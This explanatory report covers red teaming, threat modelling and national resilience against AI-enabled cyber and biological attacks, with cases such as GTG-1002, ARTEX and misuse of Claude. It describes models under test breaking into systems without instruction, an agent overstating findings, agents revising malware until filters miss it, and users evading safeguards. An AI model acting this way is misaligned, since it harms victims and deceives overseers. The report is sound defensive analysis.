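# Red teaming, threat modelling and national resilience against AI-enabled cyber and biological threats

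## What is tested, who tests it and what resilience means

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary, within agreed limits, to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. Such a test is based on a threat model, which is an account of who might attack what, by which steps, and where an AI model would help. Companies that build the most capable AI models, and some governments, now use both to learn how far a model could help someone break into computer systems or cause a disease outbreak. Governments also have to plan for attackers who get that help anyway, perhaps from a model that anyone can download and alter. This planning is for resilience, which means keeping essential functions going during an attack and recovering quickly after it.

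### From war games to language models

Red teaming and threat modelling are both older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red teaming to the tactical war games of the Prussian army in the early 19th century. According to The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news service, blue pieces stood for the Prussians, most of whom wore blue, and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

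Computer security took up the idea in the same years. The CyberWire notes that early mainframe designers had nothing close to a threat model. In 1965, operators met in California to discuss how outsiders might "penetrate" the new machines. In 1971, the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an early operating system. By June 1997, the target had grown from one machine to a country's services. In the exercise Eligible Receiver 97, the National Security Agency (NSA) played the red team, and power and communications companies took part.

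Sandia National Laboratories' *Keep telling yourself* describes how the laboratory's red team works. The team first asks a client's executives about their worst nightmares, to learn what they most want to protect. It assumes that an attacker can find out how the system works, and it uses only publicly available attacks that it announces in advance, yet it still breaks in. It then hands over data on where and when it attacked and how long each defence lasted. The first half of this procedure is a small threat model, and the second half is a test based on it. An ordinary penetration test can skip the threat model because it looks for flaws in a given computer system, regardless of who might want to exploit them.

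*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-team exercises for AI several years before they became routine. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, adopted them from about 2022. DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another, Anthropic paid crowd workers to coax harmful answers out of its models, and OpenAI brought in outside specialists before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful systems to share their red-team results with the government. President Trump has since rescinded the order.

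The meaning of red teaming has shifted over time. A bank's red team attacks the bank, but an AI developer's red team may attack the developer's own product or test whether the product would help a stranger attack somebody else. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says that what counts as AI red teaming "remains fuzzy" and observes that the label reassures the public and investors. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming should be treated as a specialised branch of computer-security red teaming, partly because AI testers tend to neglect the ordinary software around a model. The claim that a company "red-teamed" its model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the testers examined, which attacker they had in mind and what would have counted as a failure.

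### Capability, safeguards and resilience

Much confusion in this field comes from failing to separate three questions: what a model can do, whether its safeguards work, and whether society can withstand the misuse they don't prevent.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or off. If a model refuses to help plan an intrusion, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have helped. Testers need to know this because someone may later find a way around the refusal.

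Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, account monitoring and restricted access. A red team tests them by trying to get forbidden help from the protected product. The model may answer a forbidden question with useless information, so a successful attempt does not prove danger.

The evidence on whether society can absorb the remaining misuse comes almost entirely from outside the model. It includes how quickly companies fix their software, whether hospitals have working backups, and how soon a laboratory would notice an unusual cluster of illness.

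A very capable model behind strong safeguards may do less harm than a weaker one with none. Users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so the potential harm depends almost entirely on capability and resilience. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", has a similar effect. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) warned that it transfers the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by six large AI developers.

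### Uplift, marginal risk and thresholds

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with only the other available tools. If a trainee finds two of ten flaws planted in a practice network using a search engine and ordinary software, and six when also using the model, the uplift is four flaws. Nobody can come fresh to the same task twice, so studies usually compare two similar groups, one with the model and one without.

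Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including public models and tools. If a free, downloadable model would also have brought the trainee from two to six, the new model adds almost nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) records that Amazon's policy makes this comparison, since it concerns help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The comparison is fair to any single release, but if developers measure each model only against the one before, a long run of small additions can pass while the total risk climbs.

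A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer has committed to stronger protection. For example, a developer might promise to restrict access to any model that lets a moderately skilled person find and exploit new, high-value software flaws. Thresholds can also be based on computing or risk. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the amount of computing used in training is the easiest thing to measure, but more computing does not always mean more risk. A limit on the probability or severity of harm addresses risk directly, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Capability is easier to assess than risk and more closely tied to it than computing is, and it has become the most common basis for cyber thresholds. These thresholds still require judgement, because many policies refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift without fixing an amount.

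A resilient organisation can keep working even when an attack succeeds. For example, a hospital might lose its booking system to extortionists but keep treating patients using paper records and restore its computers from backups within two days.

### Who does what

The developers' internal teams do most of the testing. They get the model first, can examine it during training, and see how customers use it afterwards. They also work for the company that wants to sell it, which is one reason for bringing in outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the organisations that OpenAI named in November 2026 to work inside its laboratories: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments mostly concern whether the models behave as OpenAI intends and whether its monitoring would catch them if they did not. A developer needs other specialists to test whether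 a criminal could get useful help from a model.

Two government bodies specialise in testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded by the British government in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models and has built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising and measuring attacks. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact point in the US government for testing, working through voluntary agreements and concentrating on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that President Trump's order of 29 September told agencies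 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which most likely explains the new name.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. An Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *After Mythos*, a memo on US policy by Rosen and Covino, had recommended at least $84 million a year. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure on the centre's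 findings, while others think the move could bring it more prominence and money.

Other agencies defend against attacks. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on protecting themselves and helps manage serious incidents. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), within the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian federal networks and supports the operators of services such as power and water. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the cyber defence of federal systems among the priorities that an executive order of June 2026 set for agencies, including Homeland Security.

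Public health bodies have the corresponding job for disease. The UK Health Security Agency, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization watch for outbreaks, help identify the cause and advise on how to contain them. They do much of this work in the same way whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate.

The people who discover what a model can do are rarely the people who would have to cope with the result, so information has to pass from one group to the other. Rosen and Covino want a central federal hub under the Director of National Intelligence, who could combine secret intelligence with the testers' findings. Meserole would rather strengthen the channels that companies and agencies already trust, arguing that this is faster than building new institutions. A hub is more likely to connect a classified warning with a test result, but it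 also depends on companies continuing to volunteer what they know, which is a reason to start from relationships that already work.

### One imagined release

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a new model. Its analysts start by reading incident reports and records of banned accounts. They find that extortion groups use existing models to write deceptive emails and sort stolen files, but get stuck when they reach unfamiliar industrial equipment. The analysts use this to write a threat model in which a small criminal group attacks a regional water company and the industrial equipment is the obstacle.

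Suppose, as a rough estimate, that twenty such groups try each year and one gets past the obstacle. If four would get past it with the new model's help, the expected number of successful attacks quadruples. To test whether the model can give that help, the testers switch off its safeguards and run it on a cyber range with similar equipment. It overcomes the obstacle in three out of ten attempts, which crosses the developer's threshold.

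The developer adds safeguards, and a red team spends some weeks trying to get the same help from the protected version. The team finds two ways around the safeguards, which the engineers close. Managers then review the capability result, the safeguard result and an estimate of the remaining risk, and decide to release the model to vetted defenders first and to the public a month later.

Software makers use that month to find and repair flaws. The water company cannot replace its old equipment that quickly, so it takes the equipment off the internet and rehearses running the pumps by hand. Biological tests show that the same model gives better laboratory advice than its predecessor. The developer tightens its filters and briefs the government, which checks that DNA suppliers are screening orders and that public health laboratories could detect an outbreak early. After release, the developer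 catches a customer attempting misuse and adds the case to the evidence for the next model.

An early mistake affects every later step. If the analysts had picked the wrong obstacle, the testers could have measured it perfectly and the engineers could have closed every gap the red team found around it, but the managers would still have approved the release based on results that had little to do with the real danger.

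### How cyber and biological threats differ

A software company can often write a repair within days and send it to millions of machines. Protecting people against a new virus is slower. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any earlier vaccine, but regulators did not authorise them until December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Manufacture and vaccination then took much longer. A company can also restore lost files from a backup, but deaths cannot be reversed, and an infection can spread from person to person with no further effort by the attacker.

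Testing differs just as sharply between cyber and biological threats. On a cyber range, a model can carry out a complete attack with real tools, and testers can then reset the network and repeat the test as often as they need. No responsible tester can carry a biological attack through to its end, so researchers rely on written questions, planning exercises and supervised laboratory work with harmless materials. These methods therefore give less direct evidence of real-world harm than cyber tests do. Laboratory studies are also slow, expensive and few in number because they need trained staff, safety approval and weeks of participants' time.

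Cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts can check a threat model against many real incidents. Deliberate biological attacks, however, are so rare that past attacks provide little evidence of how often a better-informed attacker would succeed.

Biology favours the defender in one respect, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Defenders can intervene at each of these points, for example through companies that sell synthetic DNA. A cyber attacker needs little beyond a computer and a connection, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that fully autonomous systems could attack many targets at once, continuously. But a software owner can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw, and may fix it the same week. Better biological knowledge also helps vaccine designers, but their vaccines still have to be tested in trials and manufactured.

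The contrast is weaker where operators have old software and little money. Meserole singled out small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which skilled attackers may once have thought not worth the effort but which automation could make worth attacking. A patch may be available for years before such an operator can install it. Until then, the operator has to rely on equipment kept off the internet, working backups, and staff who know how to run the service by hand.

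## Collecting evidence of how attackers already use AI

Analysts need to establish what attackers have already done with AI before they imagine what attackers could do. For each case, they try to find out what the attacker wanted, what the model did, what people did, whether the attack worked, and who besides the first reporter can confirm it. The hardest question is what would have happened without the model, because the use of AI in a crime doesn't by itself establish uplift. Break-ins by models under test, such as several in 2026, raise different questions because no attacker directed them.

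### Who sees what

AI developers have the closest view of how attackers use their models because they can read the attackers' requests, which victims never see. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's investigators learn of suspicious activity from detection software, outside partners or public reports. They then review what the user did, try to identify the user, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the safeguards.

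But a developer sees only its own users, and only part of what those users do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a consultant who used the company's model Claude to design a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on other models, on local machines, so banning the consultant did not stop it. Anthropic also presents its cases as the most notable it found, not as typical ones, so nobody can estimate how common misuse is by counting them.

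Incident responders, the specialists whom victims call in, can struggle to tell whether an attacker used AI. They see the damage but rarely the attacker's screen, and malicious code written by a model can look much like code written by a person. Many of their employers also sell security products. In MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, an executive at the security company Elastic cites the firm's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. He concludes that defenders must automate too. The figure may well be right, but Elastic has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

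Intelligence agencies can draw on informants and intercepted messages, so they may know of plots that never reach a court. But outsiders can't check their evidence, and an agency usually faces worse consequences for missing an attack than for warning too often.

Auditors have less at stake than the companies that report attacks. For *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials, academics and companies and held a meeting of experts. But GAO took its examples of recent attacks from industry reporting. A case can therefore appear in a company's report, a government audit and a newspaper when all three rely on one company's account.

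### The main cyber cases

By mid-2025 there was already a varied record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get people hired under false pretences, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

The best-known case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, and it disclosed the campaign that November. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), explains that the group connected the agent to freely available security-testing tools so that it could run them instead of only suggesting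 commands. The agent looked for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through networks and collected data, and it decided many of the next steps itself. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

That percentage is a share of steps and doesn't reflect how much each step mattered. A person who picks the right target may contribute more than an agent that runs a thousand scans. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude overstated some findings and reported login details that did not work, and that only a few of the intrusions succeeded. AI CERTs, a training company, notes that some researchers urge caution because little has been independently validated. The disclosure included no server addresses or file signatures, so other defenders could not search their own records for the same intruder.

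A year later, other organisations have seen similar operations, which makes the general picture much easier to believe. On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source platform that uses a language model to run several stages of an intrusion. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attackers had used it since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI cited attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Amazon's decoy computers separately recorded ARTEX agents in October and early November. In the most prominent campaign, attackers stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to pay for the search for more keys.

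On 30 November, CISA warned about this class of tools, which it calls agentic offensive frameworks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes the agency saying it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA did not say how many incidents there were or which federal agencies they affected. This confirms that attackers now use agents for several stages of real intrusions, though it does not confirm the details of GTG-1002.

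The FBI's alert also shows how much a single developer can miss. Chinese models were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX it describes, and a family of cheap DeepSeek models was well ahead of the rest. An American company's misuse report would contain little or nothing about those attacks.

Most attackers that Anthropic catches still use AI mainly for preparation. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The share that scored medium or higher on the company's risk scale rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise. They included only accounts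 with enough detail to classify, and the scale measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack succeeded.

GAO describes two 2026 cases in which AI helped attackers in different ways. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly got into several devices with credentials stolen in earlier incidents, because the devices had ordinary security weaknesses, namely weak passwords and no two-factor authentication.

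In the June case, a more capable operation, the attacker built a laboratory in which several AI agents tested malicious code against different security products. The agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tried them in test environments and reported the results. The attacker set the task, and the agents did much of the repetitive work. GAO's summary describes preparation, so the case is weaker evidence of harm than a confirmed intrusion.

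Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that used a similar idea in live operations. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. People stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. This case has more outside support than GTG-1002 did, because Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026 and Anthropic published technical traces that others can look for.

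### The NCSC's assessment

The annual review that Britain's NCSC published on 3 November 2026, *State of the Cyber Nation*, covers more than one company's users. Новини.LIVE's *Британська розвідка назвала Росію та Китай головними кіберзагрозами*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the fullest account of what the agency says attackers do now. According to the report, the agency says AI already helps attackers gather information about targets, write deceptive messages, find software flaws and write code to exploit them, but the people who direct the operations remain important.

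The NCSC judges that China intends to use AI against critical infrastructure and is best equipped to do so. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has seen Russian attackers retrain open-source models for their own intelligence needs instead of building models from scratch. Developers can't ban these attackers, because they run the models on their own computers.

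The 2026 review describes growth in a practice the agency had already reported a year earlier, when it said that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models. The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns* lists uses including reconnaissance, sorting stolen data and research into software flaws.

Eastern Eye reports that the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that by 2028 AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure, and that Russia and China will use AI more routinely in cyber operations. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association, says only that such a ransomware attack will "likely" happen. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%, while "likely" means roughly 55–75%.

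The ransomware forecast is also fairly easy to fulfil, because one attack on one hospital would be enough, even if the criminals could have carried it out without AI. In the agency's pessimistic scenario for 2028, which is much more serious, powerful tools reach inexperienced attackers as well as state groups, and attacks around the world become more numerous and more sophisticated.

In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would enable more state and non-state attackers to break into systems. The FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once, which suggests that this has begun.

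The NCSC's main argument is that old weaknesses matter more than new methods. In its words, "AI did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them." ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* supports this, reporting that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services, all of which were familiar routes long before chatbots. CISA agrees that AI tools increase speed and scale but do not change the techniques or the flaws that attackers use.

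This is right about methods, but it may understate how speed affects defences. Automation exposes obscure companies with unusual systems, much as Meserole warned about small operators of essential services. Help Net Security reports that Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, said faster detection does not solve the problem, because an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour.

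Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 malicious actions they observed to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, which seems to support the NCSC. But they found that the catalogue has no entry for an agent that links techniques together and decides what to do next, so analysts who count techniques will not see the shift to such agents.

National incident counts do not yet show a surge either. In the year to the end of August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant, down from 429 cases supported and 204 classed as nationally significant the year before. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, and these totals do not separate attacks that used AI from others. When NCSC chief executive Richard Horne warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, he was forecasting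 a rise that these figures do not show.

### What is on record for biology and terrorism

Evidence on biological threats is much scarcer. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists who asked for help with tasks such as planning studies, analysing data and writing grant applications. Some had hidden their location or purpose to get around the company's controls. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and the same research could help people develop vaccines or treatments. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reports in *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng phát triển* that a 30-day review by the company found about 35 separate research cases with worrying signs.

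These cases show that scientists doing potentially dangerous research want to use leading models and that some will evade restrictions to do so, but not that anyone built a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* presents the five cases as evidence of what the models can do, but Anthropic's remark about the models' abilities referred to its capability evaluations.

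Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made a similar distinction in a speech on 13 October 2026. He said that MI5 had caught terrorists "seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he named biological weapons as the misuse that worried him most, but called it "not yet realised". Answering questions afterwards, he distinguished the danger that AI could give dangerous knowledge to people with little skill from the danger that it could generate new pathogens. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5 to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

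Press accounts of the speech don't identify any individual plot, and the phrase "seeking to exploit" doesn't establish whether the AI was useful. However, attackers have consulted chatbots before some confirmed attacks. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a truck outside a hotel in the city in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Federal investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had also used an AI chat program to research explosives. Both attacks were conventional, and neither shows that the attacker would have failed with an ordinary search engine. None of these agencies or companies has reported a biological attack, or an advanced plot for one, to which an AI model is confirmed to have contributed.

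### What an absence of cases can show

How much this absence means depends on how many cases investigators would expect to see if the danger were real. Suppose one AI-assisted biological plot begins every two years on average, and investigators recognise half of them. They would then expect to record an average of 0.5 cases over two years. If plots arise independently, there is about a 61% chance that investigators would record none in that time, so an empty record would be unsurprising.

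Suppose criminals are estimated to carry out 100 AI-assisted cyberattacks a year. If investigators recognise one in ten, they would expect to record about 20 cases in two years, and recording none would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high. By the same reasoning, the absence of recorded biological cases can count against the claim that AI has already made biological attacks common, but it is very weak evidence about whether AI has raised the chance of a rare one.

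The absence of evidence is harder to interpret because attackers can conceal what they are doing. Anthropic points out that a sophisticated group can hide its purpose from its own staff, as the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat did with thousands of researchers. Such staff would believe they were doing ordinary science, so their requests to a model would look ordinary too.

The record also lags behind the technology, so several years with few serious incidents involving older models are poor evidence about newer ones. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The company says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current ones.

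## Writing a threat model

A threat model sets out where a new AI model would make a difference, and to whom, in enough detail for someone to test the prediction. The developer has to predict this before release because incident records cover only past attacks, which used models that attackers could already get.

### From a harm to a test

Analysts choose the harm first, because the attackers and the steps of the attack both depend on it. The Frontier Model Forum advises starting with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Companies can look for these outcomes by studying past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. They can also survey experts or hold workshops for AI researchers and security specialists.

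Next, the analysts describe the attacker's skill, money, time and intent. Intent is easy to neglect, but it affects which obstacles matter. An extortionist who meets a well-defended company can move on to an easier one, while a spy who wants one company's designs has to get past that company's defences.

The analysts then list the steps that lead to the harm and mark the bottleneck, the step at which most such attackers now fail. It can be hard to find because incident records mostly describe attacks that made some progress, and investigators rarely hear about criminals who gave up. The Forum therefore suggests tabletop exercises, in which specialists talk through an attack stage by stage.

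The analysts now ask whether the model removes the bottleneck. Even a model that can describe an attack in detail may not. If a gang fails because it can't launder the money, a model that writes excellent malicious code doesn't solve its problem.

Finally, the analysts turn the answer into a claim that a test can measure. "The model helps hackers" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that people with two years' experience in office IT are more likely to take over a forty-computer practice network within eight hours if they use the new model than if they use a search engine and the models already public. The Forum calls a test aimed at such an obstacle a bottleneck assessment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise breaks each scenario into measurable steps so that analysts can later quantify them.

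A threat model needs a separate argument that success on the test is evidence of the ability to overcome the obstacle. The Forum mentions SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, as a benchmark that companies might connect to a threat model, but skill at repairing a program is only indirect evidence of skill at breaking into a network.

The analysts should also write down their assumptions about the attacker's tools and skills, so that they know what to revise when new evidence arrives. For example, anyone who had assumed that small groups could not automate an intrusion should have revised that assumption after the FBI's ARTEX alert in November 2026.

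### Grading attackers and dividing up an attack

"A skilled attacker" could mean a talented student or a military unit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by using a scale with five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Nevo and colleagues devised the scale at RAND in 2024 for a study of how to protect AI models from theft.

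An OC1 operation is an amateur attempt by one person with a few days and up to about $1,000. At OC2, a capable individual spends several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 covers criminal syndicates, with roughly ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state's cyber agency, with about a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million. At OC5, such an agency treats the target as a top priority and may commit a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

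The grades describe operations rather than organisations, so the same agency can run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. Analysts can also use them to state concerns about AI concisely, for instance that a model would let an OC2 individual do what now takes an OC3 syndicate.

Analysts usually divide the attack itself into stages, using a description borrowed from computer security. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's aim. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Anthropic's researchers used to classify misuse, is more detailed and groups techniques under fourteen broad purposes, such as getting in or stealing data. Murray and colleagues select the ones that matter for each scenario and estimate how AI would affect them. These descriptions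 help analysts avoid skipping a step, but real attackers go back, repeat steps and change their route.

Public policy documents divide a biological attack into broad stages, such as planning, acquiring materials, production and release. At some stages, the obstacle is a lack of practical skill or access to equipment, which written advice may not overcome.

### A ransomware attack, step by step

Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, including one in which a small OC3 group uses ransomware against a small or mid-sized firm. The table sets out a similar case in words.

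| Step | What holds the group back now | How a model might help | What test would reveal the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a victim | Researching each firm takes time | Sort public information on thousands of firms | Compare its choices among invented firms with those of experienced analysts |
| Get in | Staff notice clumsy messages; two-factor login blocks stolen passwords | Write convincing messages; spot outdated software | Send simulated messages to consenting volunteers; try a practice network with known flaws |
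| Gain control of the network | Few members can work in an unfamiliar network without raising an alarm | Guide weaker members or carry out the work itself | Run the model on a cyber range with active defenders |
| Find and copy valuable files | The group doesn't know the trade or the language | Translate, sort and summarise documents | Hide sensitive files in an invented archive and count how many it finds |
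| Lock the firm's files | Security software blocks familiar malware; offline backups survive | Adapt the malware | Use isolated computers with current security software and backups |
| Negotiate a payment | Each negotiation needs a persuasive person for days | Handle many negotiations at once | Role-play with professional negotiators |
| Collect the money | Police and exchanges trace payments | Give general advice, probably of little use | Ask financial crime specialists to review its advice |

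The bottleneck for this group is probably gaining control of the network. Criminals can buy stolen passwords, but perhaps only two or three of the group's ten members can do the work that follows. Few of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude at this stage. A bottleneck could explain this, but the groups that get this far may also not need help.

If an AI model guided the less skilled members, the group could attack several firms at once. Negotiation might then become the bottleneck, so testers have reason to examine later steps that seem unimportant today.

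This example also shows why a success rate alone can mislead. Murray and colleagues separate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. If a model let each group make five times as many attempts, it would multiply the harm even if the success rate stayed the same.

### Novices, experts and models that act alone

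A novice who repeats known work lacks knowledge that experts already have. Many people could be such novices, but each can do at most what experts could already do. Testers can measure the danger with an ordinary uplift study, and developers know roughly which information to withhold.

There are few experts attempting something new, but one success could defeat defences designed for familiar threats. A study of novices cannot measure this danger, so testers need experts working on unsolved problems. A filter that recognises known dangerous material may miss a new idea. MI5's Ken McCallum drew the same distinction for biology.

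Most developers have focused on novices. The Frontier Model Forum found that their cyber policies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though such groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's policy was an exception in January 2026, because its highest level also covered a model that lets a well-resourced expert develop and use new strategies against well-defended targets.

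In estimates by Murray and colleagues covering nine scenarios, AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse. The usual argument for concentrating on novices is that experts gain less from help because they need less of it. This is plausible, but the estimates do not support it as a general rule. They are tentative, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

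A model that attacks without instruction needs a separate threat model. The Forum reports general agreement that developers should add safeguards once a model can carry out a whole cyberattack without human intervention, but a criminal could still have ordered that attack. When a model under test breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, as several did in 2026, analysts have no criminal whose budget and intent they can describe. They have to ask instead what task the model had, which systems it could reach and who would have noticed the break-in. To test for this threat, evaluators give the model a legitimate task and an opportunity to exceed its permission, then record what it does.

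### Comparisons and connected steps

Comparing an AI model with the wrong baseline can produce a misleading result, even if the attacker and bottleneck are well chosen. Murray and colleagues use a baseline with little or no AI, which suits their question of how much AI as a whole changes the risk. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs to know the marginal risk of that release, which a comparison with no AI would exaggerate.

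Analysts can also go wrong by multiplying the chances of success at each step as though the steps were independent. Suppose an attack has three steps, and half of all groups are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average pass rate at each step is 50%, so multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But the skilled groups complete the attack 72.9% of the time and the others 0.1%, so the overall success rate is 36.5%, almost three times as high. Access to a capable model could also make success at different steps correlated, because the model can help the same attacker with all of them.

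*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that assuming events are independent can also understate extreme losses and those that accumulate across systems. For example, a flaw in one popular program can expose thousands of firms on the same day. Researchers have proposed using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These represent the problem better, but they require estimates of all those dependencies, and data on cyberattacks is already scarce.

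### A proposal for measuring uplift across four kinds of weapon

Studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift have been hard to compare because each made these choices differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that testers fix these choices as explicit criteria before collecting any data. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, then applied their criteria to a model before its release.

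The attacker they model is a non-expert with a little training. In the biological part, for example, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a relevant degree. Except in the nuclear part, where they set no minimum, the researchers excluded people with no training because they thought such people could not act on the model's guidance. They also excluded experts, reasoning that experts can already plan an attack and that most safety policies focus on people whom a model would newly enable.

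The 527 participants wrote plans that nobody carried out. In three of the four scenarios, a lone attacker with $7,500 aimed to harm at least 100 people. In the fourth, a nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 tried to obtain and move material. One group planned without the model and revised their plans with it on a second day. Another group never had the model, and a third had it from the start. This design separates the model's help in writing a new plan from its help in improving an existing one. Sixty-seven specialists helped score the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

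Uplift counted as material only if plans made with the model scored higher on at least one measure, by at least 10% of that measure's range. The difference also had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and appear in both new and revised plans. Three further criteria covered whether the model taught at an expert's level, whether it gave practical technical instruction and whether the plans seemed likely enough to work.

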